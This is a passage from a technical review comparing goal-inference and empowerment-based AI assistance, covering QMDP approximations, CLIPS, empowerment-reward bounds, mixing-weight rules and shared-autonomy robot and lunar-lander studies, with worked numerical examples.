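Here, b(g) is the posterior probability of goal g, and Q_g(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s and then helping with g as well as possible. The cost can be the number of steps the person needs.

The earlier assistant could clear the way to cell A by pushing a block onto cell B, and it gave a probability of 0.4 that the person wanted A and 0.35 that they wanted B. Suppose the other cells on its list share the remaining 0.25. If the assistant pushes the block onto B, the person needs 3 steps if they want A, 20 if they want B and 6 otherwise, an average of 9.7. If it pushes the block against a wall instead, the person needs 5 steps for A, 5 for B and 6 otherwise, an average of 5.25. The assistant therefore pushes the block against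 the wall, although this slows the person down if they want A, the most likely goal.

### Helping before the goal is clear

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies this rule to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. The system estimates the goal from the joystick movements and moves the arm in the direction that lowers the expected cost fastest. Far from any object, the cost for each goal grows in proportion to the arm's distance from it, so the arm moves in the average of the directions toward the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

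For example, suppose there are two cups ahead of the arm, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right. If both are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel and the arm moves straight ahead, which helps with either cup. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the forward pull is still 0.71, but the arm is also pulled sideways by 0.42 towards the likelier cup. If the cups were directly to the left and right, no movement would help with both, so the robot would add nothing until one became likelier. The robot therefore helps more as its confidence rises, as it should in a hybrid, but without a second objective or a mixing weight.

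Ten people grasped objects using this expected-cost system and a conventional one that predicts a single goal and blends in help for it. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less with the expected-cost system, but felt more in control with the conventional one. They also leaned towards preferring the conventional system, although this difference was not statistically significant.

The results were clearer in a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to spear a bite of food with a fork. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, found that the conventional system helped only 31% of the time, because it took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough. The expected-cost system turned the fork and moved towards all the bites from the start. Participants succeeded more often with it, and this time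 they preferred it. Neither task tests how well the rule avoids irreversible mistakes, because an arm that has drifted towards the wrong bite can move back.

### CLIPS

An assistant's choice of how to help matters more when doors are locked and keys are scarce. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and words. For each candidate goal, CLIPS uses a noisily rational model to work out how the person and the assistant would act together. It checks how well the person's actions fit each joint plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give their instruction if they had that plan in mind. Starting from a uniform prior, it combines this evidence into a posterior and takes the action with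 the lowest expected cost.

The researchers tested CLIPS with a simulated person on 30 gridworld puzzles, in which the goal is one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a household simulator. They also tested versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only their actions.

| Assistant | Task | Probability given to true goal | Share of best help options chosen | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
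|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | Gems | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | Gems | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | Gems | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| CLIPS | Household | 0.63 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Words only | Household | 0.37 | 96% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | Household | 0.25 | 84% | 1.30 |

In one puzzle, the person asks the assistant, CLIPS, to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only one leads to both the blue and the green gem, and CLIPS unlocks that one. It does this without an empowerment bonus, even though such a bonus is meant to produce this sort of behaviour.

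In the gem puzzles, the actions-only version gave the true goal a probability of 0.31, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess, and its plans were 68% longer than those of CLIPS. Averaging over a flat posterior can avoid some harmful moves, but it gives the assistant little direction. A hybrid would rely on its bonus in this situation, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test one, and their goal set always contained the true goal.

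Both CLIPS and the robot-arm system update their posteriors only on what the person does. If an assistant treated its own movement towards a goal as evidence, it would become surer of whatever it already believed. An assistant that had not yet moved might conclude that the person's goal needed no help. A hybrid would need the same precaution, because otherwise its bonus could fade without new evidence from the person.

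### What does the QMDP shortcut get wrong?

To choose the best action exactly, an assistant would have to plan for everything it might learn later, which usually takes too much computation. Both systems instead use an approximation known as QMDP or hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the assistant will know the goal for certain after its next action. The assistant can then score each action separately for each goal, as if it knew that goal was the right one, and average the scores.

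In symbols, exact planning finds one policy π, or way of behaving, with the lowest expected cost. QMDP finds the best policy for each goal and then takes the expectation:

E_g[min_π V_g^π(s)] ≤ min_π E_g[V_g^π(s)]

V_g^π(s) is the total cost of following π from state s when the goal is g. The left-hand side can't be larger, because a separate policy for each goal is at least as good as one policy for all of them. QMDP can therefore underestimate costs but not overestimate them.

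Suppose a person is standing still and needs one of two tools, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The assistant can hand over a tool, ask which one the person wants, or wait a moment. It loses 1 point for handing over the right tool, 10 for handing over the wrong one, 1 for asking, and 0.5 for waiting.

| Next action | Expected cost according to QMDP | Lowest expected cost if waiting reveals nothing |
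|---|---|---|
| Hand over the likelier tool | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 2.5 |

An assistant that plans with QMDP waits instead of asking, because the method assumes that the person's goal will become known anyway. It therefore assigns no value to the information a question would provide. If the person gives no clue, the calculation comes out the same at the next step, and the assistant keeps waiting.

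QMDP can also undervalue waiting. Sometimes an assistant can learn the person's goal only by standing back and seeing which way they turn. QMDP assumes that the assistant will learn the goal either way, so it adds no value to waiting for the information gained.

Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little in shared autonomy, because the person is always moving the joystick and so provides information without being asked. They add that frequent questions would probably annoy people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that their assistant would benefit from planning to gather information, for instance by asking questions.

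These errors do not make a strong case for an empowerment bonus. QMDP assumes the goal will soon be known, so it overrates states from which every listed goal is still easy to reach. It therefore already tends to keep those goals within reach, as it does when it waits with the tools. But it has no incentive to find out what the person wants, and a bonus for the person's influence doesn't directly provide one.

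### Where the two approaches meet

When the posterior over goals is flat, maximising expected success and maximising empowerment can lead to the same choice. Suppose the person's goal is equally likely to be any of N cells, and they can reliably reach k of them. Their chance of success is k/N and their empowerment is log2 k. Both rise with k, so an assistant maximising either would choose the same action.

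Empowerment and expected success can rank layouts differently when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of three rooms. In one layout, they can always reach two of the rooms but never the third, so they succeed 67% of the time and have 1 bit of empowerment. In another, they can head for any room but reach it only 70% of the time, and otherwise end up in one of the other two at random. They then succeed 70% of the time but have only 0.40 bits of empowerment. A bonus would therefore favour the first layout, even though the person is slightly more likely to reach the room they want in the second.

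Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured how often such disagreements arise in 50,000 random one-step situations, each with eight actions and five equally likely goals. They compared empowerment with individual power, a measure of how likely a person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. Here, individual power ranks situations in the same order as expected success. The rank correlation between individual power and empowerment was 0.58, so the two measures put about 79% of pairs of situations in the same order. Every outcome was also a possible goal, which favours agreement. The match could be much worse in a world with many outcomes that nobody wants.

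### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a more general link between the two approaches. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

The inequality J ≥ (e/β)√E sets a minimum for J, the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is their effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less. β is how reliably they choose good actions, and e is about 2.718. If E is 1 and β is 5, J is at least 0.54. If β is 10, the minimum falls to 0.27, so the same empowerment guarantees less reward for someone who acts more reliably.

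The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough period, where a person ends up depends on what they want and not on where they are now, so their actions can't carry more information about the distant future than about their reward. Second, a noisily rational person's actions reveal a lot about their reward only if some actions are much better for them than others. A person with a lot of influence must therefore be able to obtain a fair amount of reward.

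The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Rewards are spread evenly over states.** No state is more likely than another to be what the person wants. For other distributions, Myers and colleagues say the objective needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want.
- **Every state is reachable.** The proof uses this to treat the distant future as independent of the present, which rules out permanent traps. It therefore leaves out mistakes that nobody can undo, where a fallback would be most useful.
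- **The horizon is long.** The result holds when the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count, is close enough to 1. The main grid experiments used 0.9, which looks ahead about ten steps on average, and the theorem doesn't say whether that is enough.
- **The person is noisily rational.** They also take account of how the assistant behaves, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who misunderstands what the assistant will do.

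Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that the assistant will help any particular person. An assistant could make nine of ten equally likely goals easy to reach and the tenth impossible. The average reward would be high, but a person with the tenth goal would get none.

The theorem also doesn't show that the assistant with the highest effective empowerment gives the highest reward. If an assistant worked out the goal and did the whole job, the person would get what they wanted, even though their later actions might have no influence. A hybrid therefore has to reduce the bonus once it knows the goal.

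### When could a bonus still help?

The clearest case for the bonus is a goal missing from the assistant's list. Suppose the assistant in the block example can also leave the block in a doorway, for an average of 4.5 steps instead of 5.25 for the wall. Expected-cost assistance chooses the doorway because its average is lower and the six cells behind it are not on the list. In a grid of 25 cells, the person can then reach 18 cells instead of 24, a loss of 0.42 bits. A bonus worth more than about 1.8 steps per bit would make the assistant choose the wall.

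The bonus protects the room as a whole, but it ignores the person's goal, so it may do little to keep a block off a single cell that isn't on the assistant's list of possible goals.

A bonus might also help when the true goal is on the list but the assistant has the wrong model of the person. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. A wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always put their block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time.

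Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person wants the wide shape. If the person puts a block at the side, the probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape can't get it, however reliably they act.

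The person has no influence over the final shape, so an empowerment bonus would give the robot a reason to respond differently. But the robot would not necessarily choose the right response. If it always put its block on top, the person could choose between the tall shape and a tower of four blocks. That would give the person as much empowerment as a choice between the two shapes people might want.

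Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem without a bonus by having the robot assume that people choose moves to show it what they want. A block at the side then signals the wide shape, and a block on top signals the tall one. They prove that this approach is optimal when each goal has its own signal that the person can give without extra effort. QMDP is then exact, because the robot knows the goal after one step.

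The solution depends on people signalling. If they act as though they were working alone, half of those who want the tall shape will put a block at the side and get the wide one. If the prior is the same and matches how often people want each shape, the new robot would then fail 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the original. A bonus may therefore be useful when the designer doesn't know which model of the person is right.

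Poor planning is another possible reason to add the bonus. An assistant that looks only a few steps ahead may not notice that a move will cut off a goal later. The same can happen if it judges how hard a goal is to reach by distance alone, as the robot-arm system did, because a block on top of a goal doesn't change the distance to it. An empowerment bonus based on where the person can actually go could make up for this. A better planner would too, if there is enough time to run it.

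### Would a broader prior be better?

When the person's goal may be missing from the assistant's list, the main alternative to a bonus is to add more goals to the list. The two can be equivalent. For example, an assistant that gives 90% of the weight to expected success under its posterior and 10% to the share of all states the person can reach is maximising expected success under a posterior that reserves 10% for goals spread evenly over all states.

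Adding those goals to the prior has several advantages over a bonus. The assistant can then use the person's actions to update the probability of each goal, whereas a bonus with a fixed weight applies in the same way in every state, whatever the person does. The designer can give more probability to goals that people often have, and can include a "none of these" option. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many steps a bit of empowerment is worth.

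CLIPS considers every goal in turn, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this stops working when there are too many goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that an assistant can handle far more. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in a Minecraft-based game without knowing the design in advance. There are more than 10^400 possible structures, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier research of this kind. A neural network predicts rewards and the person's actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. These assistants were much more effective than those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

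Even a list this long contains only structures, and adding more won't cover other kinds of goals, such as exploring the area or practising building alone. An empowerment bonus could help someone who wants to explore by keeping paths open, but it might do little for someone who wants to practise without help.

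## How is the weight between the two terms set?

A hybrid assistant has to compare actions that help with the likely goal against actions that keep the person's options open. One way is to give each action a single score:

score(a) = (1 − w) · Σ_g b(g) · G_g(a) + w · ΔE(a)

b(g) is the posterior probability of goal g, and G_g(a) is the progress that action a makes towards g, on a scale where 1 means the action does everything the person needs. The sum over goals is the expected goal progress. ΔE(a) is the change in the person's empowerment in bits, and w is the mixing weight. At w = 0 the assistant considers only the listed goals, and at w = 1 it considers only empowerment.

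A designer can keep the weight w fixed, derive it from a minimum level of goal value, tie it to how spread out the posterior is, or switch it from 1 to 0 once the assistant is confident enough. Researchers have tried the first two with an empowerment term. The other two come from shared autonomy, where an uncertain robot usually falls back on the person's command.

In an invented example for comparing the rules, a person wants either A or B, which start out equally likely. Each step they take is four times as likely if they want A as if they want B, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98 over three steps. The assistant can choose between two actions. Action X gives full progress towards A and none towards B, and reduces the person's empowerment by 1 bit. Action Y gives 0.2 progress towards either goal and increases their empowerment by 0.5 bits.

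### A fixed coefficient

Du and colleagues multiplied the person's empowerment by a fixed coefficient and added the result to the rest of the assistant's reward. They first tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 in their lander study. A coefficient c ranks actions the same way as a mixing weight w when c = w/(1 − w), so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.

Even with a fixed weight, an assistant can switch from protecting options to pursuing a goal, because the expected progress from X rises with the probability of A. With w = 0.3, the assistant in the example chooses Y at first and switches to X after the person's second step.

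The weight has to fall within a narrow range. Below 0.17, the assistant chooses X before it has any evidence. Above 0.35, it never chooses X, even when it is certain that the person wants A. The range also depends on the actions available. If X reduced empowerment by 4 bits instead of 1, the range would be 0.06 to 0.15, which doesn't overlap with the original one. No fixed weight would then make the assistant avoid X without evidence and choose it once certain in both situations.

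### A floor on goal value

Instead of choosing a weight directly, a designer can decide how much goal value the assistant must preserve and let it maximise empowerment within that limit. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, developed this idea for an agent that pursues its own goal and protects its own empowerment. They define goal-directed empowerment as the solution to this problem:

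maximise I(S′; A | s) over P(A | s), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄(s)

A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information between them. Q(s, A) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes A from state s and then acts optimally for its goal. Q̄(s) is the minimum that Q(s, A) must reach on average. Ordinary empowerment has no such minimum, so it allows any way of choosing actions.

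To solve the problem, Catenacci Volpi and Polani add μ times the goal value to the mutual information. If the agent would meet the floor anyway, μ is zero and the result is ordinary empowerment. A stricter floor requires a larger μ. When μ is very large, the agent takes the best route to its goal.

The multiplier μ is an exchange rate between goal value and information. In most of the grids, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. If the information is measured in bits, then at μ = 0.03, being one step closer to the goal counts as much as 0.03 bits, so one bit counts as much as about 33 steps.

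Catenacci Volpi and Polani used the same μ in every state of a grid because they found no good general rule for setting a separate floor in each state. Their experiments therefore show how an agent behaves when the exchange rate between the two terms is fixed and the implied floor varies from state to state.

In one grid, the shortest route to the goal runs through a narrow tunnel, where the agent has few options, and the way round is much longer. An agent starting in front of the tunnel behaves as follows:

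| μ | Value of one bit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33 steps | Stops at the tunnel entrance |
| 0.04 | 25 steps | Stops one cell inside |
| 0.17 | 6 steps | Goes through and reaches the goal |

At μ = 0.03, the agent keeps waiting and never reaches the goal. Moving one cell closer gains too little to make up for the options it would lose in the tunnel, and the long way round starts with steps away from the goal. The goal value in the agent's calculation assumes that it will head for the goal after the next few moves, so each wait counts as a delay of only one step. An assistant planning with QMDP can wait indefinitely for much the same reason.

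This agent knows exactly where its goal is, so uncertainty about the goal doesn't explain why it stops. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare its behaviour to that of an agent that doesn't fully commit to its current goal because a new one might replace it. In a hybrid assistant, a fixed multiplier could cause the same failure and leave a person without help even though their goal is clear.

This problem would be hard to spot from the average goal value. Averaged over the grid, the value of the action sequences the agent considers is −14.61 at μ = 0.03 and −13.88 at μ = 0.17. The two values differ by less than one step, even though one agent stops at the tunnel and the other reaches the goal from every starting point.

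### Does keeping options open pay off?

In another grid, the agent can end at either of two goals. The route to one crosses cells with an extra penalty, and the route to the other crosses cells where the agent is more likely to slip sideways. With μ = 10.2, the agent risks slipping, as an agent that maximised reward alone would. With μ = 6.7, it accepts the penalty to keep more control over its movements.

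Both agents first go up the middle of the grid and turn only when they have to choose. An assistant that waited to commit like this would have more time to watch the person. However, the agents here choose based on the value of control and use no evidence about which goal anyone wants. An assistant would have to add that evidence by averaging Q over the goal posterior.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani also tested whether keeping options open helps when the goal changes. One agent took the shortest route, through a tunnel, while the other used μ = 0.03 and took a longer, more open route around it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the agent on the open route did no worse than the other after the change, and may have done slightly better.

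This is weak evidence for the bonus. The comparison counts reward only from the moment the goal moves, and if the goal stays where it is, the longer route only loses reward. A small benefit after a change therefore has to be weighed against how often goals change. The two authors suggest that a video-game companion could use their method to carry out a task while protecting the player's empowerment, but they did not build one.

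In the example with A and B, a fixed floor on expected progress would not produce a gradual handover. If the floor is 0.2 or lower, Y always meets it and the assistant never chooses X. If it is between 0.2 and 0.5, only X meets it, so the assistant chooses X from the start. The floor has to rise as the posterior sharpens. For instance, the designer could require expected progress to be at most 0.7 below the best available. Y would then be acceptable until the probability of A passed 0.9, which happens at the second step.

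### Policy blending and confidence

In shared autonomy, researchers have long adjusted a robot's influence according to its confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a blend of the person's input and the robot's action:

u = α · u_person + (1 − α) · u_robot

The robot predicts what the person wants, works out how it would achieve that, and combines that movement with the person's command. The weight α is the person's share of control. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that this share should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

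A blend like this averages the person's action with the robot's. If the person steers left round a post and the robot steers right, an equal blend goes straight into the post. A hybrid assistant averages scores and then chooses one action, so it would pass the post on one side or the other.

Confidence can be measured by distance. In the 2013 experiments, as Javdani and colleagues describe them, confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, a robot 10 centimetres from a cup has a confidence of 0.75. This rule does not use the person's earlier steering, so confidence rises even when the robot is drifting towards the wrong cup.

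The weight can also depend on p, the probability of the most likely goal. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, tested a rule that gives the robot a share of (np − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of goals. The robot has no control when all goals are equally likely and full control when it is certain of the goal. In the invented example, this rule would leave the fallback a weight of 0.40 after one step and 0.12 after two.

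Other designers cap the robot's share. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), that share grows with the robot's confidence but stops at 0.8, so that the person can always correct the robot. A hybrid could similarly keep w above some minimum. In the example, any minimum below 0.35 would still let the assistant choose X once it was sure.

Confidence about the goal is not the only thing that matters. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) also takes account of how confident the robot is that it can carry out the task:

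w_R = σ[κ(αβ − τ) − δ]

In this formula, w_R is the robot's share, α is its confidence in the person's intent and β is its confidence in its own ability. The term δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the person's and the robot's commands differ in direction. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, τ sets the midpoint and κ sets how sharply the share changes around it.

If τ is 0.6, κ is 10 and the two commands agree, a robot with a confidence of 0.9 in both the intent and its own ability gets a share of 0.89. If its confidence in its ability falls to 0.5, its share falls to 0.18, even though its confidence in the intent is still 0.9. A hybrid that set the weight from the goal posterior alone would drop the empowerment bonus when it was confident of the goal, even if it couldn't help with that goal.

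### A weight that follows entropy

The entropy of the posterior measures how spread out it is over all the listed goals. To get a weight between 0 and 1, the assistant divides it by the largest value it could have:

w = −Σ_g b(g) · log b(g) / log n

With n equally likely goals, w is 1. As one goal becomes certain, w approaches 0. In the invented example, the weights and scores are:

| Steps seen | Probability of A | w | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
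|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | Y |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.50 | 0.42 | Y |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | X |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.23 | X |

The choice changes at the second step, though only by a small margin. An assistant with no bonus would choose X from the start, because X's expected progress is 0.5 and Y's is 0.2. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the lost bit represents. If X made B impossible to reach, the designer could give X negative progress for B. With a value of −1, expected progress alone would favour Y at first and X after one step.

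When the weight falls also depends on the assistant's model of the person. If the person's steps were only twice as likely under A, the probability of A after two steps would be 0.80 and the weight should still be 0.72. An assistant that assumed a ratio of four would have reduced it to 0.32.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses this entropy weight in a robot arm, with the person's command as the fallback. The robot uses the person's joystick movements and gaze to estimate how likely they are to want each object. It then plans a movement that minimises a weighted sum of two distances. The distance from the position the person has commanded counts in proportion to w, and the average distance from the objects, weighted by their probabilities, counts in proportion to 1 − w.

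Twenty people used an Xbox controller to pick items from a container in a set order. They took an average of 4.4 seconds per item with the entropy-weighted system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two systems that relied on distance. They also moved the joysticks less with it. They rated how much control they had similarly for the entropy-weighted system (5.65 out of 7) and the faster distance-based system (5.80).

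These results show that an entropy weight can work with real people, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the weight. The system also used gaze and began helping earlier, and the study did not test the same system with a fixed weight. The system reached 90% confidence in an object after 2.6 seconds on average, so it had little need for a fallback during much of each short task.

*Entropy based blending of policies for multi-agent coexistence* (Rother, Herbert and colleagues, 2025) compares its weighting method with equal weights. Its agents have their own tasks but can also help others, for example by passing an ingredient across a kitchen. When one action is clearly best for an agent's own task, the agent mostly pursues that task. When several actions seem about equally good, it gives more weight to helping.

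In simulated cooking and navigation tasks, this rule did better than weighting the agent's own task and helping equally. Equal weights sometimes left an agent undecided because its own task and helping called for opposite movements. In a food-gathering game where everyone had the same goal, the two rules did about equally well. The study supports adjusting a weight to the situation, but the entropy involved is that of the agent's own choice of action, not of another person's goal. Equal weights are also only one fixed setting, and another might have done better.

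### What entropy leaves out

The normalised weight w depends on how many goals are on the list, including unlikely ones. If an assistant lists two goals and thinks them equally likely, w is 1. If the list also contains 23 goals that the assistant has ruled out, w falls to 0.22, although the assistant is just as unsure which of the two the person wants.

The same thing could happen with the robot arm, which had six possible objects. If the posterior were split evenly between two of them, w would be 0.39. The inferred goals would then outweigh the person's command and pull the arm towards a point midway between the two objects. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of goals still plausible would avoid this, but the designer would have to decide what counts as plausible.

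Entropy also doesn't depend on which goal is more likely. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who may be reaching for a large water glass or a small pill bottle, which needs a more precise grasp. Suppose the best share of control for the robot is 0.3 for the glass and 0.9 for the bottle, and that errors in either direction are equally bad for both. The best share is then 0.78 if the bottle has a probability of 0.8, and 0.42 if the glass does. The entropy is the same in both cases, so an entropy rule would give the robot the same share.

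Farhadi and colleagues train a neural network to set the robot's share from the whole posterior, the state and nearby obstacles. They also prove, under certain assumptions about how performance varies with that share, that the best amount of assistance decreases with entropy and increases with how restrictive the surroundings are. This result supports the direction of the entropy rule, but not its exact shape. It also suggests that a weight based on entropy alone leaves out useful information.

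A hybrid could learn its mixing weight in a similar way if it could practise with many simulated people whose goals were known. The weight would reflect their goals and habits. It might be least reliable for someone whose goal was not among those simulated, which is when the empowerment bonus would be most useful.

### A hard switch

With a hard switch, the assistant maximises empowerment until the posterior is sharp enough and then works only towards the inferred goals. *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions* (Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for a robot that a person guides with occasional directions. The robot estimates the goal and the person's preferred path together. It follows its own plan if the entropy of this joint estimate is at most 1.6, and otherwise follows the person. This threshold is equivalent to about three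 equally likely combinations of goal and path if entropy is measured in bits, or about five if in nats (units based on natural logarithms). Unlike the normalised weight, the threshold doesn't change when the designer adds goals that the robot has already ruled out.

Switches can make an assistant change behaviour abruptly. If the threshold in the example is a probability of 0.9, the assistant switches to goal-directed help after the second step. One step in the opposite direction takes the probability back to 0.8, and the assistant returns to maximising empowerment. It might push a block aside and then push it back. Engineers commonly address this by using two thresholds, so that the assistant starts pursuing a goal at 0.9 but stops only if the probability falls below, say, 0.7.

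A smooth weight does not necessarily prevent this. A robot arm can change its movement gradually, but an assistant that must choose between X and Y switches all at once. With the entropy rule, the same step back would raise w from 0.32 to 0.72 and make the assistant return to Y.

All four kinds of rule can produce the same behaviour in the invented example:

| Rule | No steps seen | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
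|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.3 | Y | Y | X | X |
| Fixed weight of 0.4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Floor 0.7 below the best expected progress | Y | Y | X | X |
| Entropy weight | Y | Y | X | X |
| Switch at a probability of 0.9 | Y | Y | X | X |

The rules lead to different choices when the stakes change. If X reduced empowerment by 4 bits, an assistant with a fixed weight of 0.3 would never choose it. The floor and the switch would still allow X after the second step because, once they have ruled out Y, the size of X's effect on empowerment makes no difference to them. Under the entropy rule, the assistant would wait until the third step. Of these rules, only the entropy rule would require more certainty before a larger loss of options and still allow the assistant to commit.

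### How much goal progress is a bit worth?

The scores in the example treat one bit of empowerment as worth the same as completely serving the person's goal. Nothing in the definition of empowerment justifies that rate. If one bit is worth k units of progress, the second term in the score becomes w · k · ΔE, and the entropy rule gives these results:

| Value of one bit (k) | When the assistant first chooses X |
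|---|---|
| Less than 0.15 | After one step |
| 0.15 to 1.04 | After two steps |
| 1.04 to 4.04 | After three steps |
| 4.04 to 13.9 | After four steps |

Valuing a bit at 1.05 instead of 1 would therefore delay the change by one step. The entropy rule determines how the bonus fades, but the designer still has to choose its initial size.

A weight that works in one setting may not work in another. If the assistant counts outcomes several steps ahead instead of one, the bonus grows even though the person's situation hasn't changed. Adding movable objects to the state can have the same effect.

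The useful amount of influence also depends on the person's possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with the entropy of the goals, which is log2 N bits when N goals are equally likely. Someone with four possible goals needs only 2 bits of influence to choose reliably between them, if the result of each action is certain. Empowerment can be much higher, and the extra bits may concern things that don't affect any of the goals. An assistant that values empowerment at a constant rate per bit would value those extra bits as much as the useful ones.

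A designer could estimate the rate by asking people how much delay they would accept to keep a particular option open. In the grid with a doorway, for example, someone who would rather wait than have the block left there values one bit of empowerment at more than about 1.8 steps. Asking about several situations would show whether a single rate was reasonable. If the implied rates varied widely, the designer would need a better measure of which options people care about.

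A hard switch avoids having to combine bits with goal progress, because it uses only one of them at a time. But just below the threshold, the assistant would give up any amount of expected progress for a tiny gain in empowerment. A floor lets the designer state the acceptable loss in steps or some other unit of goal value, which is easier to understand than a rate per bit. However, a small change in the floor can still have a large effect, as the tunnel example shows.

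The choice of empowerment measure can also change how fast the bonus fades. Effective empowerment can already fall as a person becomes more predictable, so multiplying it by a falling entropy weight may make the bonus disappear sooner than the designer intended.

### Uncertainty about the list itself

Normalised entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is about which listed goal is correct, but not whether the correct goal is on the list. Like the posterior in the corridor, the weights in the example would be the same if the person wanted an unlisted third goal in the direction of A.

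Zurek and colleagues observed this in a simulated robot arm with two possible goals in its model. When the input followed the best path to a goal outside the model, the probability of one modeled goal soon rose to nearly 1, and the probability-based rule gave the robot full control. They point out that any rule based only on the posterior would have a similar problem. An entropy weight would have fallen almost to zero, and a hard switch would have left its fallback mode.

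## Has a combined design beaten goal inference alone?

No published study appears to have compared a hybrid assistant with both goal inference alone and empowerment alone. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues (2020), who had people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot's help. Adding a small empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward roughly doubled the rate of successful landings. But the bonus had a fixed weight, and the copilot without it was poor at inferring where the person wanted to land.

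More recent studies test one of the two parts or combine goal inference with something else. Yang and colleagues trained empowerment and goal-based assistants separately. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot combines learning the goal with making progress on the task, rather than with empowerment. In a November 2026 review of research on empowering assistants, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues concluded that this research leaves out the person's goals. Du's 2023 dissertation, *Human-Centric Reward Design*, presents the same gridworld and lander experiments as the 2020 paper.

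In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue against inferring a particular person's goal, because goals change and behaviour does not reliably identify them. Their proposed robot models how people would act for each possible goal, but forms no belief about which goal anyone has. Their working hypothesis is that this design is enough to make an assistant safe and useful. If so, a hybrid wouldn't need goal inference. They leave the experiments to a companion paper.

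### The lander copilot

In Lunar Lander, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The six commands combine the main engine (on or off) with side thrust (left, right or none). The landing site changes from game to game, and most people find the game very difficult.

Du and colleagues' copilot observed the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the flags. It stored the player's last 20 commands and earned a reward for landing at the right site. To land there reliably, it had to learn what the commands implied about the site, so it inferred the goal implicitly, without producing a posterior over possible sites.

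A second version of the copilot also received the variance proxy as a bonus, with a fixed coefficient. The program computed the proxy from the craft's final positions in 10 simulated flights.

The method for sharing control comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The copilot estimates the future reward from each command, discards those too far below the best, and carries out whichever remaining command is closest to the player's. A tolerance α sets the cut-off. Suppose the best command is worth 10 points and the worst 0. With α = 0.6, the copilot accepts any command worth at least 4 points. With α = 0, it accepts only the best. Adding a bonus changes these values and therefore which of the player's commands the copilot overrides.

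One reviewer told Du and colleagues that this already looked like the combination of goal-oriented and goal-agnostic help that their paper described as future work. That seems right, since the version with the bonus is a simple hybrid with a fixed weight, and the version without it is a form of goal inference alone.

### Results with simulated pilots

Du and colleagues first trained a pilot that could see the landing site. It landed successfully 58.2% of the time on its own. They then made four impaired versions:

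- The laggy pilot repeats its previous command with a probability of 0.85, so each choice lasts almost seven steps on average.
- The noisy pilot gives a wrong command 30% of the time.
- The sensor pilot fires the side thrusters towards the site but never uses the main engine.
- The inactive pilot does nothing.

They trained copilots with and without the bonus for 500 games and tested each copilot with each pilot. The table gives the success rate with the best copilot of each kind, averaged over 10 training runs.

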